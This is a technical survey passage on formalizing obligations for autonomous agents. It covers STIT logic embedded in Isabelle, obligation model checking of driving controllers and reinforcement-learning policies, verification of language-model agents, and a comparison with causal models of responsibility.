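Another approach is to translate STIT into a logic that already has good software. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties as well as individual things. The translation, called an embedding, turns each STIT formula into a function that gives its truth value at every world, and [a]φ becomes "φ is true at every world in the same cell of a". Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool then passes questions to several automated provers, and its Nitpick tool looks for finite models and counter-models.

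*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) tested this approach on the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act gives many duties to particular agents, such as the providers or importers of an AI system. Some duties arise from another agent's failure. For example, if an organization that assesses AI systems no longer meets its requirements, the national authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the organization's designation.

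They began with a logic of conditional obligation that has no operator for agency. One test used two rules: a high-risk system ought to comply with the Act, and if it does not, someone ought to inform the authority. Given a system that did not comply, Isabelle proved that someone ought to inform the authority. Nitpick confirmed that the rules were consistent and that they did not imply the absurd duty to kill everyone. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023) embeds a related logic, also without an operator for agency, and uses the embedding to study the logic's axioms and assess ethical arguments.

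Agency proved harder to automate. Lawniczak and Benzmüller embedded the logic from *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, which combines choices, duties and time. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model. They suggest that the logic has only infinite models, and their published conditions guarantee this. Every world has a later one, the "later than" relation is transitive, and no world is later than itself. In a finite model, the sequence of later worlds would eventually return to an earlier world in the sequence, making that world later than itself. Nitpick's failure is therefore no evidence that the logic is inconsistent, but it leaves the designer without counter-models.

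The published code also contains two mistakes that affect what it can prove:

- The condition meant to express independence requires only that, for any world, some world lies in the same cell for every agent. The original world always meets this condition, so it has no effect. Two robots could then have contradictory duties about the gate, which the six-step proof rules out.
- "Settled" is defined as true at every world in the model, not just at those that belong to the present moment. If it is settled that today is Tuesday, it would follow that it will always be Tuesday.

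As an alternative, Lawniczak and Benzmüller added a stit operator to the logic of conditional obligation. The operator's only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true, which makes it much weaker than cstit. In some models, an agent would count as seeing to everything that happens, so robot a would ensure that there is no jam even when b merely happens to wait.

One version gave each agent a separate set of obligations. It handled duties that arise after a violation, and the model finder Nitpick found models with up to two worlds. The other version used one general obligation operator that takes the agent as an input. It was more flexible but struggled with such duties, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. Modelling two robots with two actions each requires at least four worlds, more than Nitpick found with either version.

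| | Lyon and van Berkel | Athena encoding | Isabelle embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | finds a proof or a counter-model | checks a proof | searches for proofs and finite models |
| Certain to give an answer | yes | no | no |
| What a person supplies | duties and facts as formulas | duties, facts and guidance for the proof | duties, facts and a correct embedding |

### What the proof search leaves out

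Lyon and van Berkel's language describes a single moment. It can express that Yara ought to arrive before noon, but not that a robot that accepts a job now ought to finish it later, or that one agent's breach gives another a duty at the next moment. They leave temporal and conditional duties to future work. The language also has no operators for groups, so the prover cannot derive what the pair of cyclists ought to ensure. Adding an operator for every group would make the logic undecidable with three or more agents.

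Even without these additions, deciding a formula with two or more agents can take exponential time or worse. Under the independence rule, for example, a search that has created m ordinary labels may need another label for each of the mⁿ ways to assign one of them to each of n agents. With ten labels and five robots, there are 100,000 such assignments.

A designer can tell the program that each robot has at most k actions, but this creates more branches. If the limit is four, then whenever five histories lie in five different cells of one robot, the program has to try all ten ways of putting two of them in the same cell.

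The 2024 article gives the algorithm in pseudocode and describes writing and evaluating theorem provers as an important next step, so it contains no running times. Lyon and van Berkel point out that the proofs may be longer than necessary and include irrelevant premises, which makes them harder to use as explanations. They regard the proofs and counter-models as explanations for experts, and an operator without training in logic would need a translation. Lawniczak and Benzmüller have made their Isabelle files available for download, so other researchers can correct the conditions and repeat the tests.

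## Model checking of vehicle controllers and learned policies

Once a controller has been built or trained, a model checker can examine it directly. Whether the system has a given obligation must be checked separately from whether it meets that obligation. The system has the obligation if every action its values rank as best guarantees the required result, and it meets the obligation if what it actually does guarantees that result. A delivery robot whose values reward only speed may have no obligation to avoid a school crossing, yet avoid it on every trip because its route goes elsewhere. Another robot may have the obligation and breach it because its software picks an action that its values rank lower.

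The model checker that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published in 2021 tests the numerical values a designer has chosen, not how the car drives. If the designer wants the car to have a duty to yield and the checker finds no such duty, the designer needs to change those values.

### Traffic rules as obligations

Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules intended to prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Mobileye did not state the rules in a logic, so no program could derive their consequences. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote four of the six rules as obligations and permissions in Horty's dominance logic. They left out the other two, which they considered too vague. Those rules concern limited visibility and avoiding one accident without causing another.

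The rule against hitting a car from behind has two readings. On the first, a car ought to ensure that it does not hit the car ahead. This duty lapses when a collision has become inevitable. It is also absent whenever the car cannot guarantee safety over the whole period in question, which in traffic is most of the time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a car in that position as violating the rule repeatedly, but under their definition the duty does not apply to it. On the second reading, a car ought to ensure only that it does not deliberately ensure a collision. It fulfils this duty even if it pulls into a gap that will probably close, as long as a collision is not certain.

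The RSS rule that right-of-way is given, not taken, was harder to formalize. The first version says that car a ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or every other car yields to it. Suppose a is sliding on a wet road and will proceed whatever it does. Every optimal action must then guarantee that every other car yields, so a has an unreasonable obligation to ensure that they do.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this version with ⊙[a]G(¬g → ¬p), which says that a ought to ensure that it never proceeds without the right-of-way. But "if not g, then not p" is equivalent to "not p, or g", so the new rule has the same fault. If it is settled that a will proceed at the next moment, a ought to ensure that it has the right-of-way then. A designer can avoid this by imposing the duty only when a is able to stop:

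◇[a]X¬p → ⊙[a]X(¬p ∨ g)

If all cars obey a rule against taking the right-of-way and none gives it, traffic stands still. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a group obligation that all the cars together ensure at least one of them has the right-of-way. This still allows two cars to give each other the right-of-way. In the corridor, each robot would have the right-of-way, and both could enter and block each other without breaching either rule. The group obligation should require that exactly one has the right-of-way.

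Under another rule, a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as a permission: given that a car wants to change lanes, it may refrain from deliberately holding back until another car lets it in. A permission suits the rule because a car that prefers to wait does nothing wrong.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also use the logic to criticize RSS, which makes a self-driving car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. Suppose car *a* brakes repeatedly, the car behind does the same, and a third car runs into the second. Let *D* mean that *a* deliberately ensures an accident between two other cars. They read RSS as letting *a* refrain from refraining from *D*. If some of *a*'s actions guarantee the accident and others do not, *a* refrains from *D* by taking any of the others. To refrain from refraining, *a* must therefore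 take an action that guarantees the accident, so RSS permits *D*.

The equivalence is correct, but D is much narrower than helping to cause an accident. In the braking example, the second driver could have kept a longer distance, so some history in a's choice cell contains no accident and D is false. The argument covers only accidents that a's action makes certain, whereas most dangerous driving makes accidents more likely.

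All these duties depend on a single value function shared by every car. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, an earlier version of the work, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) state the assumption behind this, which is that all agents collaborate towards a common goal. They note that this assumption fits RSS, which supposes that everyone follows the same rules. It fits less well on a road shared with impatient human drivers.

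### An algorithm for controllers

To check a controller, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model it as a stit automaton, a finite graph of states in which each transition has an action and a numerical weight. A further rule combines the weights along a run into a single value, which can be the smallest weight, a discounted sum or a long-run average. If each weight is the time to collision, for example, the smallest weight is the shortest time to collision during the run. Unfolding the graph from a state gives a tree with choice cells. Two actions at a state cannot lead to the same next state, because the cells would then overlap.

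The rule for combining weights can affect which duties hold. If a run's value is its smallest weight, the duties at a state can depend on how the car got there, which does not happen with discounted sums or long-run averages. Suppose a car has already come within half a second of a crash. It can now brake, which keeps the time to collision above three seconds, or coast, which lets it fall to one. Both runs have the value 0.5 because of the earlier near miss, so the car has no duty to brake. It would have that duty if the checker evaluated runs starting from the present state, so a designer who wants the duty should use that method.

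To test whether the car ought to ensure φ, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each action available at the start, it builds a copy of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
2. It computes the highest and lowest values of the runs in each copy.
3. It discards an action if another action's lowest value exceeds its highest value.
4. It calls nuXmv, an existing model checker, to test whether every run that begins with a remaining action satisfies φ.

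The time this takes grows roughly linearly with the size of the automaton and exponentially with the length of φ. Conditional duties add a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps the condition covers. With three transitions from each state and a ten-step condition, there are up to 59,049 initial paths to check.

The published algorithm doesn't quite compute the dominance ought. In the version of the corridor where it is worth 10 for both robots to wait, waiting always yields 10 and going yields 0 or 10. Waiting dominates, but the third step does not eliminate going, because the 10 from waiting does not exceed the best value of going, which is also 10. This is easy to correct. A deeper problem is that the algorithm compares the whole range of values for each action instead of comparing actions within each background state. In Nikolai's coin game, heads yields 10 or 5 and tails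 yields 9 or 4. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions, although heads yields more whatever Dolokhov does. The algorithm is therefore suited to models with one decision maker, in which everyone else's choices are treated as chance.

Both errors make the checker keep too many actions. Any unconditional duty it reports therefore exists, but it can miss others. The errors are more dangerous for permissions, where the checker would wrongly report that robot a may go. The pseudocode for conditional duties has another error. It takes the largest of several lowest values where the definition requires the smallest, so an action worth 0 or 10 under the condition would count as worth exactly 10.

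### What the highway tests found

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied their checker to a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for joining and leaving a highway. Girault showed that no collisions occur if every car uses it. Since other cars may not use it, the automaton has a transition to the "collision" state from almost every state.

The car has no duty to ensure that it never collides, because none of its actions guarantees this. It has no such duty even on the condition that no collision ever happens. As in the corridor, such a conditional duty would require the best action to guarantee safety even on histories where the condition fails, such as those with a reckless driver. The car also has no duty to avoid a collision at the next step.

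In a modified version of the model, the other car usually avoids collisions, and a collision can occur only if the controlled car refuses to yield while the other drives aggressively. The table gives the results at the point where the car is about to merge.

| Statement | Original model | New model, yielding weighted highly | New model, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the car ought to ensure no collision at the next step | false | true | false |
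| it may refrain from deliberately driving defensively | true | false | true |
| it may deliberately ensure that it does not drive defensively | false | false | true |

The "true" in the first column is trivial because every run from the merging point in the original model is defensive, so the car never drives defensively by choice. The other two columns describe the same road with the same available actions and differ only in their weights. So the designer cannot have both a duty to avoid the next collision and permission to merge aggressively.

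The weights can also produce unwelcome results. Suppose the car is an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the highway early. The original model permits this, but in the new one the weights make it optimal, after a polite merge, to stay on the highway for at least one more step. The ambulance can then lose its permission to leave within a given number of steps, and a designer who tested only for collisions would not notice.

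### From rewards to duties

The dominance ought cannot use the rewards and probabilities with which engineers usually train agents. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) replaces it with an expected ought for Markov decision processes (MDPs). Under this definition, an agent ought to ensure an outcome if every action with the highest expected value guarantees that outcome.

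In their example, one action leads to 10 or 5 with equal probability, so its expected value is 7.5. The other leads to a second choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble that pays 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 6.8, so an agent that maximizes expected value will take the 7, and the second action is worth 7. The first action is therefore optimal, and the agent ought to ensure whatever that action guarantees. Under dominance, neither action would be better than the other.

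*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Alena Makarova and Houssam Abbas, connects the MDP to STIT by unrolling the MDP into a tree. Each visit to a state becomes a separate moment, each available action a choice cell, and each complete run a history. A strategy in the tree is optimal exactly when it comes from an optimal policy, a rule that selects the best action in every state.

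Trained agents have thousands of obligations under this definition, many of them trivial, such as starting from the start state. In the 2022 work, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore also built a search that learns from a designer's feedback which obligations are interesting. The search can reveal obligations nobody thought to test for, including ones the designer never intended.

The expected ought concerns only the present action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added the strategic form in 2024, together with an algorithm that checks it:

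1. Find an optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the values of its successors.
2. Delete every action that the policy does not select.
3. Use Storm, a program that computes probabilities in such models, to check whether what remains satisfies φ.

Here φ is typically a statement about probability, such as "the drone avoids the playground with probability at least 0.75". Such a statement has no definite truth value while the agent's later choices are open, so the deletion must come before φ is evaluated. "The drone ensures φ" then means that its policy makes the probability high enough, not that every history avoids the playground.

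The algorithm's speed was tested on a cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The model had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over 3 million transitions. Times are reported for seven of the 20 formulas tested. Checking each obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop, while checking whether the agent had any strategy that ensured the same results took 47 to 63 seconds. The obligation checks were probably faster because they delete actions, which leaves fewer than 200,000 transitions to examine. These times make it practical to check a single agent with tens of thousands of states.

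### When several policies are best

An agent strategically ought to ensure only what every optimal policy guarantees, but the checker examines only one optimal policy, chosen by a tie-breaking rule if there are several. If a person ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and the rule happens to select a policy of going today, the checker wrongly reports a duty to go today.

A negative answer is still reliable, because one optimal policy that fails φ shows that the duty does not exist. But a positive answer is reliable only if the optimal policy is unique, and ties can easily occur. In one of Makarova and Abbas's examples, which has only six states, two policies share the highest value among those that meet the constraint.

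Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that the algorithm could check all optimal policies instead. A program can do this without listing them. It keeps every action tied for best, deletes the rest, and uses Storm to compute the lowest probability of the desired result under any remaining policy. If that probability is high enough, the duty holds. Value iteration produces approximate numbers, so the program also needs a tolerance for deciding when two actions are tied.

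The algorithm also does not answer the second question, because it examines the best policy computed from the rewards, not the trained policy. If the agent learned imperfectly, the checker may report that the drone has a duty to avoid the playground even though the drone flies over it. To find out whether the drone meets the duty, an engineer has to delete the actions that the trained policy does not take and check what is left.

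### Changing a policy to meet a duty

When the policy that is best under the given rewards fails a requirement, the designer can change the rewards or the policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer to change the policy, because adjusting rewards to balance several norms can become arbitrary. Their example is a drone that carries a heart for transplant across a small grid in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The drone receives 10 points for each step at the hospital and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. The fastest route passes over a playground, and they require the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

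Three methods of adjusting the policy were tried. A line search tests mixtures of the highest-utility policy and the policy that best avoids the playground. The average-gradient method moves the policy in a direction that compromises between utility and avoidance. The alternating method improves avoidance when the probability of avoiding the playground is below the threshold, and improves utility otherwise.

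| Method | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| rewards alone | near 0 | 142 |
| line search | near 1 | about 110 |
| average gradient | near 1 | just below 110 |
| alternating gradient | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

The alternating method limits the loss of utility to about 15% by using nearly the whole risk allowance, so the drone still flies over the playground on about a quarter of its trips. A designer who sets a minimum probability of 0.75 for avoiding the playground will get little more than that. The probability also oscillates around the threshold during the search, so the final policy needs its own check.

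A variant allows the drone to cross the playground if it first visits a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The published formula requires at least a 0.9 probability of visiting the checkpoint when the probability of crossing the playground is at least 0.75. This permits a drone with a 74% chance of crossing to skip the checkpoint. The intended rule needs a crossing threshold near 0.25. The policies also have no memory, so the drone cannot behave differently after the inspection, and visiting the checkpoint yields a utility below 40. Adding "the cargo has passed inspection" to the state would solve this.

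They also test a duty that is supposed to arise after a violation. The drone ought to reach the checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7, but the wind blows it north, and it then ought to return to the start. Returning is sensible, but the drone violated nothing, because choosing the right direction already gave it the required probability. To test a duty that follows a violation, the model should have the drone choose the wrong direction.

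In a further experiment, agents explored 24 random grids without knowing the rewards. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions, kept them from breaking the rule during training. Agents that followed only the utility gradient never learned to comply by themselves, and without the shield their average probability of compliance would have been below 0.2. With the alternating method, the average rose but levelled off below the threshold.

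### Whose values create the duty?

These repairs change what the drone does but not its rewards. The best policy under those rewards still crosses the playground, so by the definition of the strategic ought, the repaired drone has no obligation to avoid the playground, even though it now does.

Makarova and Abbas deal with this by distinguishing an explicit reward, which describes the mission, from an implicit one, which gives rise to the duties. The agent should maximize the explicit reward among the policies that are optimal for the implicit one. But nobody writes down the implicit reward, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that some norms cannot be expressed as a reward for each step. One would then have to assign values to whole histories according to whether they satisfy the norm. They acknowledge that this is circular, because STIT was supposed to derive the norm from the values.

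The circularity does little harm for an engineer, since the program can use the norm directly as a constraint. But the logic then contributes much less. Makarova and Abbas note that their main theorem and its proof do not use the part of the theory specific to STIT. The remaining task is to search for a good policy that satisfies a statement about probabilities.

Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. It then goes through the states one at a time and switches to a better action if it calculates that the probability of success from that state will stay at or above the required level. They state a theorem that the search ends in a policy that satisfies the constraint and cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state.

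The proof has a gap. Suppose a robot has to reach its goal with probability at least 0.5. From the start, it has an even chance of reaching a junction or a dead end. At the junction, a slow route always reaches the goal and a faster route does so with probability 0.6. The slow route gives an overall probability of 0.5, which is just enough. The algorithm accepts the faster route at the junction because 0.6 exceeds 0.5, but this lowers the probability from the start to 0.3. The algorithm should recompute the probability from the start before accepting a change.

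This problem did not appear in the published experiments, which used models of four and six states, but the search did get stuck on suboptimal policies. In one run on the larger model, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Random exploration helped, but for a harder constraint even the best setting found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. The reported runs took between 0.05 and 0.16 seconds, but these times are little guide to how long the search would take on models of realistic size.

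### Several learning agents

All this work on MDPs models only one agent as making decisions. Makarova and Abbas say that they treat all other agents as part of the model's uncertainty. This is reasonable if the other agents' behaviour is stable, but learning agents change how they behave. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the game as non-stationary from each agent's perspective because the other agents keep updating their policies.

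In the corridor example, a verdict on robot a can stop holding even though a has not changed. Suppose that, when an engineer builds a's model, b goes in a quarter of cases. Going is then worth 7.5 to a and waiting 5.5, so a ought to go. Going avoids a jam with probability 0.75, so a meets a requirement of at least 0.75. If further training makes b go half the time, going is worth 5 and waiting 7, so a ought to wait. If a keeps its old policy, half its trips end in a jam and it no longer meets the requirement.

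No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have model-checked a STIT obligation for several learning agents, but researchers have model-checked such agents' behaviour. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) combines several trained policies into one. The model records whose turn it is, and that agent's policy selects the action. The program builds only the states that the policies can reach, and Storm computes the probabilities.

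In one test, three agents collected coins on a four-by-four grid. The program found a 0.36 probability of a collision after examining 199 states in 47 seconds. For a shortened Pokémon battle between two agents, it examined 6,720 states in under seven minutes, while a conventional model with over 31 million states ran out of memory. The program did not finish analyzing a full battle within 24 hours.

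This method answers the second question for the whole team, but it cannot show who was responsible for the collisions. Once every policy is fixed, no agent has a choice left, so in STIT terms each ensures only what is already settled. The combined policy also doesn't record which agent receives which reward, and agents that take turns never choose simultaneously, as the agents in the corridor do. To evaluate individual duties, a checker has to keep the actions each agent could have taken.

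Concurrent stochastic games keep the agents' choices separate. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the model checker PRISM-games to cases where the engineer knows the transition probabilities only within a range. The program computes guarantees for the worst case in that range, both for opposed agents and for agents in equilibrium. It does not compute obligations, but its models include the separate choices that the dominance ought requires, so they would be a better starting point than an MDP for checking whether agent a's best actions remain best whatever agent b does.

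Another approach checks each agent separately. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that use a memory of past observations. Its method treats a cooperative team as free of violations if every member satisfies its own behavioural requirement, which makes large teams easier to check. But in the original corridor, both robots can satisfy their individual duties and still jam. The method will catch every team failure only if the designer has chosen individual requirements that together guarantee success, as a closed group plan does. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies policies with memory and multi-agent systems as the settings that most clearly expose current limitations.

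### Language-model agents

No one seems to have published a check of a STIT obligation for agents based on language models, either. The closest test is in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). Their program turns each state of an MDP into a written prompt, extracts an action from the language model's reply, and adds only the states that action can lead to. Storm then computes the probability of a bad outcome in the resulting model.

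| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker on ice falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

These models are small enough to run on a laptop, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The results do show that a policy can satisfy a safety requirement by failing at the task. Mistral never fell into the water, but its policy could reach only four squares, and any path to the goal crosses seven. The verdict applies to the model together with its prompt and the program that extracts its action, which substitutes a default when it cannot find a valid one.

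The method needs a finite model of the environment and an agent without memory that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues made the replies repeatable by fixing the random seed. The method is also slow when a model reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of the five, took over four hours to choose actions for the 17 states on the ice.

Working agents that use tools rarely fit this description. Their actions depend on long conversations, and *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) points out that the range of possible outputs is effectively infinite. Researchers therefore mostly check sequences of events. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what these agents should do.

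*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five general obligations and checks them on recorded runs. One requires approval before any destructive action, such as a deletion or cancellation, and another requires approval before a payment. The check establishes whether approval came first, but not what else the agent could have done or whether it or another agent could have prevented the deletion.

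An engineer would need a finite model to answer those questions, and current work supplies some of the parts. In *ProbGuard* (2025), experts choose a set of yes-or-no statements relevant to safety, and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then estimates the probability of moving between states by counting transitions in recorded runs. An engineer could use the five obligations to sort an agent's endless outputs into a few kinds of action, such as deleting, paying, sending and asking for approval.

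Model size need not be the main obstacle. A model with ten statements and two agents, each with eight kinds of action, has at most 1,024 states and 64 joint actions per state, or 65,536 state-action combinations. The cartpole model had 750,000. Five agents would bring the total to over 33 million, so this works only for small teams.

Obtaining the probabilities is harder. Recorded runs show what followed the actions that agents took, but an obligation also depends on the actions they could have taken instead. An engineer would have to run the agents in a test environment, force them to take actions they normally avoid, and record how the other agents respond. An agent may also act differently after two conversations that give the same ten answers, in which case the model describes only its average behavior. The engineer would have to repeat the work whenever somebody updates an agent.

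A deployed language-model agent usually doesn't come with a value for every possible course of events either. Without these values, the first question, whether the agent has an obligation, has no answer in this logic. The designer has to supply them, so the first question tests the designer's code of conduct and only the second tests the agent.

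## Comparison with causal models of responsibility

After an accident, investigators want to know which agents contributed to it. A STIT formula can express that an agent guaranteed the accident, but agents often contribute to outcomes without guaranteeing them. Many computer scientists therefore analyse responsibility with structural causal models, in which an investigator changes one fact and works out what else would have been different.

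### Variables, equations and interventions

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) introduces causal models with the example of a forest fire. Three variables record whether lightning strikes, whether an arsonist drops a match, and whether there is a fire, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start a fire, the fire variable equals the maximum of the other two. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it equals the minimum. These equations work in only one direction, like assignments in a program, so changing the lightning variable may change the fire variable, but not the reverse.

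Variables with an equation in the model are endogenous. Exogenous variables stand for background factors, such as the weather or the arsonist's state of mind, and a context is a list of their values. Halpern considers only models without loops, so the context determines the values of all the other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set its variable to 0 and recalculate the value of the fire variable.

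Now suppose that robots a and b each control a valve on a tank, and that one open valve is enough for a spill. Both open their valves at the same time. In STIT, each robot deliberatively sees to the spill, because its choice guarantees a spill whatever the other does, and there would have been no spill if both had kept their valves shut.

The simplest causal test is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If we set a's valve to "shut", the tank still spills because b's valve is open. Setting only b's valve to "shut" doesn't prevent the spill either, because a's valve is open, so neither robot's action is a but-for cause.

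Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with such cases by allowing the investigator to change other variables before applying the test. In the version that Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use, X = x is a cause of φ if:

1. X = x and φ are both true.
2. Some variables off the path from X to φ can be given values such that φ becomes false if X changes. With those values, φ must stay true if X does not change, even if variables on the path are reset to their actual values.
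3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

To test whether robot a's action is a cause of the spill, we set b's valve to "shut". The spill then depends on a's action, which makes it a cause. By the same reasoning, b's action is also a cause.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the agent. Here k is 1, so each robot has degree 1/2. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has degree 1.

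*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a later version of the definition, in which the investigator may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the two open valves together are the cause, and each is part of that cause rather than a cause by itself.

### Guaranteeing a spill and contributing to one

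In a variant with three robots, a spill requires two open valves, and all three robots open theirs. As in the majority vote on opening a door, no single robot sees to the outcome, but each pair does. Again, no robot's action is a but-for cause. But if one other robot had kept its valve shut, the spill would have depended on robot a. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so each robot again has degree of responsibility 1/2.

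More generally, suppose m valves are open and a spill requires t open valves. The smallest group that sees to the spill has t members, and each robot with an open valve has a degree of responsibility of 1/(m − t + 1).

| Case | Smallest group that sees to the spill | Fewest robots that had to act differently to prevent it | Degree of each robot that opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| two robots, one valve enough, both open | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
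| two robots, both valves needed, both open | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| three robots, two valves needed, all open | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| three robots, two valves needed, two open | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The degree therefore cannot show whether a robot guaranteed the spill, and the STIT verdict cannot show whether the spill depended on it.

Suppose next that robot a opens its valve and then robot b opens its own. Only robot a deliberatively sees to the spill, because the spill is already settled by the time b acts. The simple causal model has no variable for time, so it still assigns each robot a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

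To represent the order of events, a modeller has to add variables to the causal model. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Their improved model records whose rock hits, and Billy's hits only if Suzy's does not, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the investigator may consider a case in which she does not throw and Billy's accurate throw somehow misses. If that case is excluded as unreasonable, her degree is 1/2.

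The order of the choices can also differ from the order of their effects. Suppose a opens its valve first but has a slow pipe, and b's faster pipe makes the tank overflow. In a causal model that records whose water arrives first, only b's action is a cause of the spill. In STIT, only a deliberatively sees to it that the tank will spill at some point, but b deliberatively sees to it that the tank spills within a minute. An investigator using STIT must therefore state the outcome precisely, including its time.

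The two approaches also differ over backups. Suppose a program opens b's valve whenever a leaves its own shut, and a opens its valve. In a causal model, if we hold b's valve at its actual value, "shut", the spill depends on a, so a's action is an actual cause. In STIT, the verdict depends on whether b has a choice. If b is just a mechanism, the spill was settled before a acted, so a did not deliberatively see to it. If b could have left its valve shut even when a did the same, then a deliberatively saw to the spill.

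### What each model must contain

A causal model needs an equation for every endogenous variable, and the equations must specify what would happen even under interventions nobody has tried. An engineer can usually supply these equations for pipes and valves, but predicting how a learning agent would respond is much harder. Halpern accepts that different models can give different verdicts. For example, if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a patient's cancer. He considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because the dispute then concerns which model best represents the world.

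A STIT model needs a tree of moments and each agent's choices, plus values to yield obligations. It need not specify how one agent would respond to another. The independence condition rules out any response at the same moment, though Sergot (2021) calls this condition a technical requirement that is easily avoided.

Streit's *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT* points out that STIT logics allow some counterfactual reasoning but, unlike structural causal models, cannot fully encode causal reasoning. The basic language of causal models, however, has no operators for what is settled or what an agent ought to do, and it treats a robot's choice like any other variable unless the modeller marks it as an action. According to *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a master's thesis, few people have studied how STIT logics and causal models are related.

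A causal model doesn't have to list every joint action, so twenty valves need only twenty variables and one equation for the spill. As with other compact descriptions, this makes some questions harder to answer. Chockler and Halpern report that deciding whether an event is an actual cause is NP-complete if all variables are binary, and complete for Σ₂, a class above NP, in general. To compute the degree of responsibility, a polynomial-time program needs answers to a logarithmic number of NP questions if all variables are binary, or Σ₂ questions in general.

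### Adding causes to STIT

Standard STIT can also fail to attribute harm to an agent who obviously caused it. *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who shoots Dan dead while Beth stands by, petrified. Because Beth could have hit Alice's arm, Alice's choice did not guarantee Dan's death, so under standard STIT she did not see to it. In the same way, neither valve robot would see to the spill if a maintenance robot could have closed the drain at that moment.

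One response is to restrict STIT to agents who cannot interfere with one another, and another is to give Alice a more specific choice, a way of shooting that nobody can stop. Canavotto, working with Baltag and Smets, instead added causal notions to the logic. Their version names types of action, such as "Alice shoots Dan", and specifies which types oppose which others. An investigation has three steps:

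1. Identify the agents involved and what they did.
2. Find the potential causes. An action is one if the outcome would follow in every scenario that is like the actual one except that nothing interferes with the action.
3. Find the actual causes among them, using either the but-for test or the NESS test. An action passes the NESS test if it belongs to a minimal set of performed actions that was sufficient for the outcome.

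The second step removes interference such as hitting Alice's arm, so shooting Dan is a potential cause of his death. The logic has an operator for each test: potential responsibility for the second step, strong responsibility for but-for causes, and plain responsibility for NESS causes. If two robots each open a valve and one open valve is enough, each robot is plainly but not strongly responsible. The same holds if three robots each open a valve and two open valves are needed, because each robot belongs to a sufficient pair.

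The modeller has to decide which actions oppose which. The relation need not be symmetric. For example, Alice's shooting opposes Dan's skipping rope, but not vice versa. Canavotto, like Halpern, regards disagreement about the model as part of any causal dispute. This version covers only simultaneous actions that finish in one step, so it cannot handle robots that open their valves in turn. A later chapter develops counterfactuals for choices over time. Sergot's *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in Stit* (2022) also attempts to add actual causes to STIT.

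*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) instead keeps the ordinary stit operator and adds operators for knowledge, intention, and objective and subjective oughts. The logic can then express that a robot knowingly ensured something it ought to have prevented. But the problem with Alice remains, because the stit operator still requires an agent to guarantee the outcome.

### From responsibility to blame

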